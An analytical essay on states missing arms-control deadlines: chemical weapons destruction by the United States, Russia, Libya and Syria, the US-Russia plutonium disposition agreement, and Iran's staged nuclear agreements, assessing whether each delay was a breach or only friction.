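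The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. An original member with a stockpile had to begin destroying it within two years and to destroy 1 per cent within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of it within ten, by 29 April 2007. A member that expected to miss the final date could ask the Conference for more time, giving its reasons and a detailed plan. As Asada explains in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an extension had to be as short as possible and could not run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the treaty entered into force.

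The drafters added the extension largely for Russia's sake. Koplow's *Train Wreck* (2013) cites the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar, who told senators in 1994 that Russia had warned it might not be able to destroy its stockpile in ten years. American officials were confident that the United States could.

The figures for amounts and deadlines below come from Koplow and Asada. The OPCW later confirmed when Russia, the United States and Libya finished.

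| State | Declared stockpile, tonnes | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | About 2,000 | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | About 1,400, mostly ingredients | April 2012 | January 2018 |
| Russia | About 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

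None of these six states finished within the original ten years. Only South Korea and India met their extended deadlines, and both had small stockpiles compared with the United States or Russia. Treating a missed deadline as a sign of bad faith in 2007 would have meant suspecting every state that had declared chemical weapons.

Two days before its destruction deadline, Albania told the Executive Council that it would be late, but it never requested an extension. It finished about ten weeks later, and the OPCW made no formal response. Asada suggests that force majeure might have excused the delay, because Albania's incinerator had reportedly burned out.

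### Why the United States was eleven years late

The United States decided to get rid of its chemical weapons before any treaty required it. The Defense Department considered most of them obsolete, and some old rockets were leaking. In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy the stockpile, and the Army expected to finish in nine years for $1.7 billion. By 2012 the expected cost had passed $38 billion.

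The work was dangerous because many of the weapons held both nerve agent and explosives in corroded casings. Workers had to take them apart in sealed plants, and engineers had to test each plant at length before it could handle live agent. Environmental permits took longer than planned. The largest plant, at Tooele in Utah, shut down from July 2002 to March 2003 after a worker came into contact with nerve agent.

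Koplow also blames two decisions by Congress. The Army had considered moving the weapons to three central incinerators on the American mainland. People living along the routes feared an accident, and in 1994 Congress banned moving chemical weapons between states, so the Army had to build a plant at every storage site. In 2010 the Defense Department concluded that moving the remaining weapons to existing incinerators was the only realistic way to finish by 2017, but the ban was still in force.

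The second decision was to require methods other than incineration at Pueblo in Colorado and Lexington in Kentucky. Communities near some of the storage sites opposed incineration because they feared toxic emissions, although the National Academy of Sciences had judged it safe. Congress imposed the requirement when nobody had shown that an alternative would work on the necessary scale. The two sites held only about a tenth of the stockpile but accounted for all of the American delay after 2012.

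Government auditors at the GAO also attributed delays to the programme's management, reporting in 2003 that frequent reorganisations and unresolved leadership problems had left the programme in turmoil. After the attacks of September 2001, the Army also moved resources to two sites with bulk containers that seemed vulnerable to terrorists. It emptied both sooner than planned, which set back the rest of the schedule somewhat.

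The United States met the treaty's first two partial targets early but needed three extra years for the third. In December 2006 the Conference extended the country's final deadline to April 2012. The United States had already told the other members that it expected to destroy only about two-thirds of its stockpile by then. The treaty allowed no longer extension, so the members granted one they knew was too short.

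The programme then did better than its forecast. By 29 April 2012 it had destroyed 89.75 per cent of the stockpile and finished destruction at seven of its nine sites. But the plants at the other two, Pueblo and Lexington, were still under construction, so for about three years the United States had almost no working capacity to destroy weapons. Robert Mikulak, the American ambassador to the OPCW, described the programme as a construction programme for the time being.

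All of this was friction, because the United States never decided to keep the weapons. But much of the delay came from the American government's own choices. In its conditions for ratifying the treaty, the Senate had told the president to look for safer alternatives to incineration and to consult Congress about requesting an extension if they would take longer. The Senate was therefore prepared from the start to miss the deadline for the sake of safety. The treaty partly supported this position by requiring members to put the safety of people and the environment first, but it did not expressly allow them to miss the final deadline to do so.

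### Why Russia started late and finished sooner

Russia's main difficulty was a lack of money. It inherited the Soviet stockpile during an economic collapse and did not begin destroying it until December 2002. It reached the 1 per cent target in April 2003, three years late.

Foreign governments helped to pay for Russia's destruction plants. Koplow puts the American contribution at $1 billion, most of it for a plant at Shchuch'ye, and the German one at $475 million. Russia counted only $970 million from all foreign donors, which it said was about 48 per cent of what they had promised. The two sides evidently counted differently, and Russia stood to gain from a low figure because it blamed part of its delay on missing aid. The donors complained about Russian secrecy.

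Russia considered incineration unsafe, so it treated the agents chemically, usually in two stages. American officials worried that someone could recover usable nerve agent after the first stage. The treaty required irreversible destruction, so the share that Russia had destroyed at any given time depended partly on whether an observer counted agents that had completed only the first stage.

By the 2012 deadline Russia reported that it had destroyed 62 per cent of its chemical weapons, a far smaller share than the United States had. It still finished almost six years before the United States, because it had already built plants at all seven of its storage sites. The slowest remaining site was a better guide to when each country would finish than the percentage destroyed. The slowest American site was a half-built plant in Kentucky.

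Russia destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, but this could not show that it had declared everything. Soviet and Russian defectors had alleged in the 1990s that scientists were secretly developing new nerve agents. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed its last declared weapon, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with an agent of the type the defectors had described. Britain held the Russian state responsible, and Russia denied it.

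### The decision of December 2011

By 2011 Russia, the United States and Libya had told the OPCW that they would miss the 2012 deadline. The other members could not extend it again without changing the treaty. They could have used Article XII, which allows the Conference to restrict or suspend the rights of a member that fails to correct a problem when the Executive Council asks it to. Asada reports that the Council did not consider this workable and never made the request. Instead, the Conference used its general power to promote compliance.

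OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) required the three states to finish in the shortest time possible and keep paying for both the destruction and its inspection. Immediately after the deadline, each state had to submit a plan with its own "planned completion date". The plan had to list every existing or planned destruction plant, the types and approximate quantities of weapons each would destroy, and, for existing plants, the amount they would destroy each year.

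The late states then had to report their progress at every regular session of the Executive Council, explain how they were handling any problems, and brief the members privately. The OPCW's director-general was to report separately, based on what his inspectors had seen, so that the members did not have to rely on the states' own accounts. The Conference would review the matter every year.

The decision also provided for the head of the Council, the director-general and a delegation of members to visit the United States and Russia in alternate years, and Libya every two years. They were to see the destruction plants and talk to officials in the capital and, if possible, members of parliament. Including legislators was sensible, because legislatures controlled the money and the American one had caused part of the delay.

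The members described the delay as an "inability to fully meet" the deadline, for reasons unrelated to the three states' commitment to destroy their weapons, and avoided calling it a violation or non-compliance. They also repeated that no further extension was possible. Russia and the United States therefore received neither a new legal deadline nor a formal finding against them.

The Conference usually decides by consensus, but this time it voted 101 to 1, with Iran against. Iran wanted the decision to recognise non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a strict time limit. According to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, the Iranian ambassador called the American position "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" but did not mention Russia, which had destroyed a much smaller share of its weapons. Sergey Batsanov, who had negotiated the treaty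 for the Soviet Union and Russia, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme. That seems likely, but Iran had still identified a weakness in the decision, which let the late states choose their own completion dates and set no penalty for missing them.

Russia planned to finish by the end of 2015 but took until September 2017, about when some outside experts had predicted. The United States planned to finish in September 2023 and did so that July. Although this overall forecast was good, the Army had expected to finish at Pueblo in 2019 and was still working there in June 2023. Readers could have learned of that delay from the annual reports years before the planned completion date, but not from that date alone.

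### Whether the delay was a material breach

Koplow considers the American violation clear because the deadline was explicit and could not be extended again, and because destroying the weapons on time was one of the treaty's most important requirements. He argues that neither impossibility nor force majeure could excuse the United States, and concludes that both it and Russia were in material breach. In his view, it makes no difference that they acted without deceit or that the remaining weapons had little military value.

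Koplow also questioned how open the United States had been. For several years American officials gave their worst forecasts in informal presentations, partly because they feared that an official admission would count as a breach in advance and give other members the right to respond. The first official statement at the highest level came in a June 2011 letter from the defense secretary, Robert Gates. Koplow wanted the United States to admit the violation publicly and accept some consequences. He thought that a powerful state that talked its way out of a deadline would weaken treaties in general.

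Most other governments, however, attributed the delays to technical and economic problems rather than political unwillingness, according to CBW Events, which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy. The OPCW's director-general told the 2011 Conference that the negotiators had not anticipated the causes. The United States was still paying for the two remaining plants, inspectors could check what it had destroyed, and in its *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* it promised to continue until it had destroyed everything. On this view, the delay did not threaten the treaty's purpose of eliminating the weapons.

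The 2011 decision partly supports both positions. It cited the members' earlier statement that complete destruction was essential to the treaty's object and purpose, which is very close to the legal definition of a material breach. But the same statement described the deadline only as important. If only destruction was essential, a state that missed the deadline but was still destroying its weapons had violated the treaty without committing a material breach. Koplow can reply that the drafters would hardly have written that "in no case" could the deadline go beyond fifteen years if they had considered the date secondary.

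Koplow is right that there was a violation, despite the members' careful wording. It is harder to say whether the violation was material, but this mattered little in practice. If other states had suspended the treaty in response, they would have suspended their own promise not to have chemical weapons, which would have defeated the purpose of holding the United States and Russia to theirs.

The United States also gained very little by being late, since it was paying billions of dollars to guard and destroy weapons it did not want. Bad faith is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the case is limited evidence about compliance because, as Downs and his colleagues would point out, the United States was carrying out a policy it had adopted for its own reasons in 1985. Members might have been less patient with a country that still had a military use for the weapons.

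### Libya's broken heater and hidden shells

Libya was late for reasons that had little to do with its intentions. It began destroying its mustard agent in October 2010, but the work stopped the following February when a heating unit failed. Civil war then broke out, and a United Nations embargo kept Libya from importing the replacement part. According to the OPCW, Libya had destroyed 54 per cent of its most dangerous category of weapons by the end of 2011.

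Muammar Gaddafi's government had also cheated. After it fell in 2011, the new government announced that it had found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, and more agent in plastic containers, none of which Gaddafi had declared when Libya joined the treaty in 2004. The cheating was unrelated to the delay, so an inspector who had thoroughly investigated the broken heater would have confirmed Libya's explanation without learning about the hidden weapons.

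### Syria's removal dates

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States prepared to bomb Syrian government targets, but then agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria applied to join the treaty on 14 September.

The treaty's ten-year schedule had expired years earlier, so the Executive Council had to set a new one. On 27 September it gave Syria until the middle of 2014 to destroy everything. The United Nations Security Council made the plan binding the same day in Resolution 2118, more than two weeks before the treaty entered into force for Syria. The resolution also provided for penalties if Syria did not comply, but the Security Council would have had to agree on them, and Russia could veto them.

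Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It met its first important deadline, 1 November 2013, by disabling the equipment it had declared for making chemical weapons and filling munitions. Destroying the chemicals in a country at war was impractical, so in November the Executive Council told Syria to send them abroad by sea. The most dangerous had to leave by 31 December 2013 and almost all the others by 5 February 2014.

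The first shipment left the port of Latakia on 7 January, a week after the first deadline. By the end of the month Syria had sent out only about 4 per cent of the most dangerous chemicals, by the American count. Syria blamed the war, because convoys had to reach the coast on roads where rebels might attack them. It asked for armour for the containers, equipment to jam remote-controlled bombs, and bomb detectors.

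On 30 January Mikulak told the Executive Council that the removal had stalled. He called the equipment requests unjustified and accused Syria of bargaining. The United States was by then 21 months past its own final deadline, though unlike Syria it had not recently used the weapons it was giving up. The United Nations secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, also reported that Syria already had enough equipment to move the chemicals. His judgement is stronger evidence than Mikulak's, because the United Nations had staff working on the removal in Syria and had less reason to exaggerate.

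After missing the February deadline, Syria agreed to a new timetable ending in late April, and by then it had shipped out more than 90 per cent of its declared chemicals. The rest were at a site near Damascus that the government said it could not reach because of fighting. The last of them left on 23 June 2014, about four and a half months after the February deadline.

The faster shipments in the spring could mean that Syria had been stalling and gave way under pressure. But its army also captured the town of Yabroud in March, which improved its position on the roads north of Damascus, so the route may have become safer. Syria may well have had both motives. A government fighting for survival had good reason to worry about its convoys, and it also had reason to slow down, because foreign governments needed its cooperation as long as the chemicals were in the country.

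### What Syria had not declared

The most serious violation was Syria's incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons, which was separate from the missed deadlines. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check the declaration. Inspectors found traces of nerve agent at places where Syria had declared none, and Syria changed its declaration repeatedly as they asked more questions. Over ten years the team identified 26 problems with the declaration and resolved only seven. The unresolved problems included Syria's failure to account for large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

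Investigators also found that Syrian government forces had continued to use chemical weapons. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that a government helicopter had dropped a chlorine weapon on the village of Talmenes on 21 April 2014. By then Syria was catching up with its removal schedule, so an observer who followed only the shipments would have thought its compliance was improving. Syria did not have to give up its chlorine, which has many civilian uses, but using it as a weapon violated the treaty.

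In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint team held the Syrian government responsible and concluded that the sarin was most likely made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, all of which Syria claimed to have handed over or destroyed. Russia rejected the findings and vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. The OPCW later formed its own team to identify attackers. That team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in Ltamenah in 2017 and in Saraqib and Douma in 2018. Syria denied carrying out any of the attacks.

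The members then used the procedure they had avoided in 2011. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, and to resolve the problems with its declaration. Syria did neither. In April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. Far more members opposed this decision than the one in 2011, partly because Russia supported Syria, but also because this decision punished a government and the earlier one had not.

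The 90-day limit was a better test for telling breach from delay than the removal dates had been. Syria could blame the war for a late convoy, but it did not need safe roads to disclose where it had made its sarin. Syria still did not provide the missing information after it was penalized.

Outsiders gained most of their access to Syria's chemical weapons sites only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and in March 2025 OPCW inspectors began visiting sites that the old government had never declared. Assad's government had declared 23 sites in 2013. The OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100 others to check, none of them covered by the timetable that diplomats had argued about in 2014. Many may turn out to have held no weapons, and looting and Israeli air strikes had damaged some before the inspectors arrived.

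## Plutonium disposition: a late programme, a changed method and Russia's withdrawal

The United States destroyed its chemical weapons late, but by methods the treaty allowed. When it fell behind in disposing of surplus plutonium, it decided to change the method, which it had promised not to do without Russia's consent. Russia suspended the plutonium agreement in October 2016, more than a year before either country was due to start disposal, and formally left it in October 2025.

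The United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in 2000 and amended it in 2010. Each promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that it no longer needed for defence. The combined 68 tonnes would be enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016).

### What the two governments promised

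Engineers can make highly enriched uranium useless for weapons by blending it with less enriched uranium, but Podvig (2016) explains in *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?* that no process that simple works for plutonium. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed making surplus plutonium as hard to recover as the plutonium in used fuel from ordinary power stations. The two practical methods it found were burning the plutonium in a reactor as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, made by mixing it with uranium, and immobilisation, which meant sealing it up with highly radioactive waste.

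Russia considered plutonium a valuable fuel and did not want to bury it. The 2000 agreement therefore required most of the plutonium to be made into MOX fuel, although the United States could immobilise some of its share. The 2010 amendment allowed Russia to use fast reactors, which it preferred, and committed the United States to using MOX fuel for its entire share. The Arms Control Association reported that the amendment also lowered the target rate from 2 tonnes a year to 1.3, because Russia's two fast reactors had less capacity. At 1.3 tonnes a year the work would take 26 years, so a country that started on time in 2018 might not finish until about 2044.

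The State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* allowed dates to change but strictly limited the methods of disposition. It set no completion date, and its dates for opening the American fuel plant (2016) and beginning disposition in both countries (2018) were only targets. Each government had to take "all reasonable steps" to build its facilities as quickly as possible, subject to available funds. If its dates changed, it had to tell the other side within 90 days and give reasons, but it did not need permission.

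Each government needed the other's written agreement to use a method other than reactors. Neither had a general right to withdraw. Russia could suspend its work if the United States cut off promised aid, but the agreement would end only when both had finished or when both agreed in writing to end it.

### The plant at Savannah River

In 2007 the United States began building its MOX plant at the Energy Department's Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *MOX Costs Spiral Further Out of Control*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, put the original cost estimate at $1.6 billion. The later estimates below come from GAO, the Energy Department's *Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility at the Savannah River Site* (2018), and *The cost of the U.S. MOX plant* (2013) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

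| Estimate | Construction cost, billion dollars | Expected completion or start |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, 2007 | 4.8 | September 2016 |
| Energy Department, 2013 | 7.7 | November 2019 |
| Contractor, July 2016 | 10.0 | 2029 |
| Energy Department, August 2016 | 17.2 | 2048 |

The first overruns came from poor planning. The Energy Department approved the cost and schedule before the design was complete, and the most important components then cost an average of 60 per cent more than expected, according to GAO's *Plutonium Disposition Program* (2014).

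The 2048 date also resulted from the department's assumption that it would receive $350 million a year, which stretched out construction and exposed it to decades of rising prices. The department allowed $5.1 billion for those price rises and the contractor less than $0.4 billion, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between their totals. GAO's *Plutonium Disposition* (2017) judged the department's estimate reliable. But the 2048 date depended on that level of spending, and a government in more of a hurry could have spent more.

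The Obama administration slowed the project in 2013 while it looked for a cheaper option. In February 2016 it asked Congress to end construction and proposed a method called "dilute and dispose" instead. Workers would mix the plutonium with an inert material, whose composition is classified, and bury it in a deep repository, probably the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Podvig put the cost at a third to a quarter of that of the MOX route. The Energy Department said the new method could also begin decades sooner.

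Members of Congress from South Carolina led a successful effort to keep the project going, and the plant's supporters argued that Russia might reject any other method. So when Russia suspended the agreement, the United States was still building a plant that its president wanted to cancel.

### Why Russia said dilution was not equivalent

Plutonium has several isotopes, which differ in atomic weight, and weapon designers want material that is mostly plutonium-239. The agreement defined weapon-grade plutonium as having no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. Burning the plutonium in a reactor uses up much of the 239 and raises the share of 240, which makes the material harder to use in a bomb. It also makes the fuel dangerously radioactive. The agreement required used fuel to emit at least 1 sievert an hour at one metre, even after 30 years, which would give an unprotected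 person an often fatal dose in about five hours.

Dilution does neither of these things. The plutonium keeps its weapon-grade mix of isotopes, so a government that dug it up could separate it chemically and use it in weapons again. A spokesman for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, argued that only changing the isotopes was irreversible (Lyman and von Hippel, *Dealing with Russia's concerns about the isotopics of disposed plutonium*, 2016). In April 2016 President Vladimir Putin complained that the American plan would preserve "breakout potential" (IPFM, *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan*, 2016).

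Rosatom overstated its case. Reactor-grade plutonium can also be made into weapons, though less efficiently. In 2000 Russia had accepted immobilisation for some of the American plutonium, which also leaves the isotopes unchanged. The Moscow Times' *How Russia Tried to Con the US Out of Money for Plutonium* (2025) points out that chemists can also separate the plutonium from Russia's own fuel again. The agreement banned such reprocessing only until Russia had disposed of its 34 tonnes, and required monitoring afterwards.

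Some criticism of the Russian method was also overstated. Dolzikova (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that Russia's fast reactors would produce more plutonium than they consumed. Fast reactors can do that, but the 2010 text required Russia to run its larger reactor so that it consumed more than it produced, and to remove the part of its smaller reactor that surrounds the core and breeds new plutonium.

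Whether dilution was good enough depends on whom it was supposed to stop. It would probably keep the plutonium from terrorists, but it is weaker against the government that owns the repository, and the studies of the 1990s rejected it for that reason. Dolzikova blames the negotiators for never settling which threat they had in mind. But Russia had the better reading, because the agreement's opening paragraphs refer to turning plutonium into "forms unusable for nuclear weapons" and each side was mainly worried about the other's weapons.

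Under the agreement, plutonium counted only after the other side had confirmed that the used fuel met the agreed standard. The United States could therefore have buried all 34 tonnes without reducing what it owed, even though changing method may let a late party deliver most of what it promised, and sooner. The solution was to get Russia's consent, as Russia had got American consent in 2010 to use fast reactors. A team advising the Energy Department in 2015 thought this precedent gave the United States a reasonable case for requesting a change of its own. It also recognised that Russia would have to agree, according to a legal case report, *Russia Suspends Bilateral Agreement with United States Disposal of Weapons-Grade Plutonium* (2017).

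### The suspension and its conditions

On 3 October 2016 Putin suspended the agreement by decree, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its inability to dispose of its plutonium as agreed. The same decree ruled out any military use of the Russian plutonium. He also sent parliament a bill listing what the United States would have to do before Russia resumed. TASS's *Russia may restart plutonium deal if US cancels Magnitsky Act* reported these conditions:

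- reduce American forces and bases in the countries that had joined NATO after 1 September 2000 to their level when the agreement entered into force
- repeal the Magnitsky Act, a 2012 American law that Russia resented, and the parts of a 2014 law supporting Ukraine that were aimed at Russia
- lift all sanctions on Russia and pay for the damage they had caused, including the damage from Russia's own counter-sanctions
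- present a clear plan for disposing of the plutonium irreversibly

Only the last demand concerned plutonium. Russia described the suspension as a countermeasure, but meeting the other demands would not have brought the United States any closer to fulfilling its obligations.

Nine years later Russia ended its participation altogether. The government sent the withdrawal bill to parliament on 31 July 2025, the lower house passed it on 8 October, and Putin signed it on 27 October, according to TASS and IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). President Trump had cancelled a summit with Putin the week before the signing, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Terminates Plutonium Disposal Agreement With US* (2025), but the government had submitted the bill nearly three months earlier.

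IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement was never in force, because Russia never officially published its ratification law. This is doubtful, because the text made entry into force depend on the two governments notifying each other, and the State Department announced in July 2011 that the agreement had entered into force. Russia's suspension bill also referred to the day this happened. As IPFM also notes, the 2025 law did not revoke the 2016 pledge against military use, so the pledge still seems to apply.

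### Was the United States already in breach?

The missed dates alone make a weak case. The American plant was clearly not going to open in 2016, but the United States could revise that target by giving notice. Russia had also missed its targets of finishing its fuel plant by 2012 and its new fast reactor by 2013. In a statement to the IAEA, the Russian Federation (2016) reported that it had commissioned the plant at the end of 2015 and brought the reactor to full power in August 2016. The important difference was that Russia could still expect to begin disposition in 2018 and the United States could not.

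A better argument is that the United States had stopped taking "all reasonable steps". The clause about available funds is a poor defence for an administration that wanted to cancel a project Congress was still willing to pay for. But reviewing a plan is reasonable when its expected cost has risen by more than half in six years, and the United States kept building during the review. A neutral judge could have decided either way.

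The change of method was not yet a breach in October 2016. Dolzikova calls Russia's accusation "technically premature" because the United States had not begun to carry out the new plan. The judges in the Danube case similarly held that diverting the river was a breach but building the substitute dam was not. But the United States had announced a plan that would break the agreement unless Russia consented, and a State Department spokesperson had said in April that no renegotiation was necessary.

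The accusation became much stronger in 2018, when the Energy Department, without Russia's consent, cancelled the MOX plant and with it the only disposition method the agreement allowed the United States to use. Russia had already suspended the agreement, but according to Ford (2020), in the State Department paper *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the United States regarded the suspension as having no legal effect. In that case the United States was still bound too. Podvig, on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), calls this one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States was at fault for violating an agreement.

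### A grievance or a pretext

Russia's complaint may have been justified, but its list of conditions is the best evidence that it had other reasons for withdrawing. Russia demanded an end to sanctions and fewer American troops in eastern Europe, and it would still have been demanding both if the United States had promised in October 2016 to finish the MOX plant at any cost.

In the same month, Reif reports, Russia suspended two more nuclear agreements with the United States, one on joint research and one on converting Russian research reactors to safer fuel, and gave American sanctions as the reason. Since Russia was willing to abandon nuclear cooperation that autumn without a late American programme as grounds, it would probably have suspended the plutonium agreement even if the MOX plant had been on schedule.

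Russia's technical objection had also grown stronger as relations got worse. In October 2015 a Russian official told a trade reporter by email that the choice of method was up to the United States, that a change would require a new protocol and that Russia was ready to talk (Bradley 2015, *Russian Official*). The following April, Podvig wrote that Rosatom officials had serious reservations about dilution but would also say that Russia didn't particularly care what the Americans did with their plutonium.

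Russia was more consistent in insisting that the change needed its consent. The official who was relaxed about the method still insisted on a new protocol, and Physics Today's *Russia abandons plutonium destruction pact with US* reported that a year later the Kremlin complained that the United States had not consulted it. Podvig thinks Russia cared little about the plutonium and that its real grievance was the Americans' disregard for a binding promise. But Russia shared the blame for the lack of talks. Reif says they had not begun because Russia was waiting to see what Congress would do about the plant, and the 2015 email also described Russia as waiting. Either government could have called a meeting of the agreement's joint commission, which would then have had to take place within 21 days.

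Dolzikova thinks the timing shows that Russia's complaint was a pretext, since Russia could have made it in 2013. This argument is less persuasive, because in 2013 the United States had only slowed the project. It proposed ending the project in February 2016, and Putin objected publicly two months later.

The United States could have tested Russia's motives by offering to address its stated objections. Before the suspension, Podvig suggested that it could let the IAEA monitor the dilution and burial, or mix the weapon-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which would change its isotopic composition without a reactor. If Russia had bargained over the details, that would have suggested a real concern about plutonium, whereas a request for sanctions relief would have made the concern look like a pretext. The United States had made no formal proposal by October 2016, so Russia's motives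 were not tested in this way.

Russia's later conduct could also provide evidence of why it withdrew. It had little to gain militarily, because it already had more weapon-grade plutonium than it could use. But the agreement restricted how Russia could run its fast reactors and reprocess their fuel, and Russia wanted to build a civilian industry around both. If it began running the reactors or reprocessing the fuel in ways the agreement had prohibited, that would suggest a commercial motive that none of its public explanations mentioned.

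## Iran: agreed extensions, announced breaches and a lapsed 60-day deadline

Iran has made three staged agreements about its nuclear programme since 2013. Negotiators postponed the end date of the first one five times before reaching the second, the permanent deal they had sought. Under that deal Iran twice went slightly over a limit and soon came back under it. Later it broke the main limits one at a time, announcing each step. The third agreement, a memorandum that Iran and the United States signed in June 2026, gave them 60 days to settle everything else. When the deadline passed, they were carrying out almost none of the memorandum.

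The disputes are mainly about enriched uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. The first few per cent take the most work, so a country with a stock at 20 or 60 per cent has already done most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

### The interim deal and its extensions

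On 24 November 2013 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany on the Joint Plan of Action. This interim deal was meant to hold the nuclear programme roughly where it was during the negotiations. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent. They renewed it in July and again in November 2014, and each time they agreed on what both sides would keep doing:

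| Period | What Iran did | Frozen money released to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January to 20 July 2014 | Stopped enriching above 5 per cent, diluted or converted its stock of nearly 20 per cent uranium gas, and let inspectors into its enrichment plants daily | $4.2 billion |
| To 24 November 2014 | Kept to these limits and began turning 25 kg of the converted material into reactor fuel | $2.8 billion |
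| To 30 June 2015 | Kept to these limits, undertook to turn another 35 kg into fuel, and accepted tighter rules on centrifuge research | $4.9 billion |

The money was Iran's own, mostly oil revenue frozen in foreign banks, and Iran received it at a steady rate of about $700 million a month. The other governments also suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and car manufacturing, but kept most of those on oil and banking. By American estimates, the remaining sanctions cost Iran several times what it was receiving, so Iran still had a reason to want the final agreement.

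Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and many members of the US Congress suspected that Iran was stalling. The inspectors' monthly reports were evidence against this. By July 2014 Iran had no uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent left as gas, the form that centrifuges can enrich further. A government using the talks to get closer to a bomb would have wanted to keep that material.

Iran's performance was imperfect. In late 2014 it fed uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge, and stopped after American officials complained. It was also slow to convert newly enriched uranium into oxide. In May 2015 it held about a tonne more enriched gas than it was allowed to hold on 30 June, the end of the period. Some critics called this a violation, although the limit applied only on that date. Iran had met the limit by then, but much of the material had not reached its intended final form.

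The negotiators did not reach an agreement by 30 June and extended the interim deal to 7 July, then to 10 July and 13 July. Under American law, Congress would have 30 days to review an agreement it received by 9 July, but 60 days if it received one later that summer. The negotiators let the 9 July date pass and finished on 14 July, which gave Congress the longer review period.

A missed deadline for reaching agreement is weak evidence of either party's good or bad faith, because neither can meet it alone. Each side's conduct while the talks continued in 2014 and 2015 was better evidence. Iran kept its programme within the interim deal's limits and the other governments kept releasing the money, so each side had something to lose if the deal expired.

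### Two small overruns of heavy water

The permanent agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg in gas form. It also covered heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium and produce plutonium suitable for weapons. Iran had to make available for export any heavy water beyond its needs, estimated in the agreement at 130 tonnes.

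On 17 February 2016, a month after the main limits took effect, IAEA inspectors measured Iran's heavy water stock at 130.9 tonnes, just over the 130-tonne limit. Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad on 24 February. The inspectors reported the overrun two days later, so most governments learned of the problem and the remedy together.

Iran exceeded the limit again in November, when inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes of heavy water, an excess of less than a tenth of one per cent. This time they reported it the next day, before Iran had corrected it, and noted that Iran was preparing to export five tonnes. Iran eventually sent 11 tonnes to Oman, and the inspectors confirmed the transfer in early December. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told member governments that Iran should avoid such situations if it wanted to maintain confidence in the agreement.

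Iran could argue that an estimate of its needs was not a hard limit, and that it had offered the excess for sale as required. The American government didn't call the second overrun a formal violation, but it wanted Iran to remove the excess. Even if the estimate was a hard limit, Iran had almost nothing to gain from exceeding it, because it had removed the core of its heavy-water reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete in January, and had no other reactor that could use the extra 100 kg.

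The overruns were still partly Iran's choice, because it kept producing heavy water when buyers were scarce. The United States bought 32 tonnes in 2016 for about $8.6 million, and Iran may have expected other governments to pay for the excess rather than argue. That would be sharp commercial practice, but well short of a decision to abandon the agreement.

In November 2019 the inspectors measured 131.5 tonnes. The excess was still small, but by then Iran had announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the limit.

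### Breaking the limits on a timetable

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year while it waited for the European governments to protect its trade. On 8 May 2019, Iran gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links, and said it would reduce its compliance further each time they failed.

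| Announced | What Iran stopped observing | What inspectors then found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | Caps on enriched uranium and heavy water | Uranium stock above the cap on 1 July |
| 7 July 2019 | The 3.67 per cent enrichment cap | Enrichment to about 4.5 per cent |
| 5 September 2019 | Limits on centrifuge research | Advanced centrifuges at work at Natanz, the main enrichment site |
| 5 November 2019 | The ban on enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant | Enrichment there from 9 November |
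| 5 January 2020 | The cap on the number of centrifuges | No immediate change |

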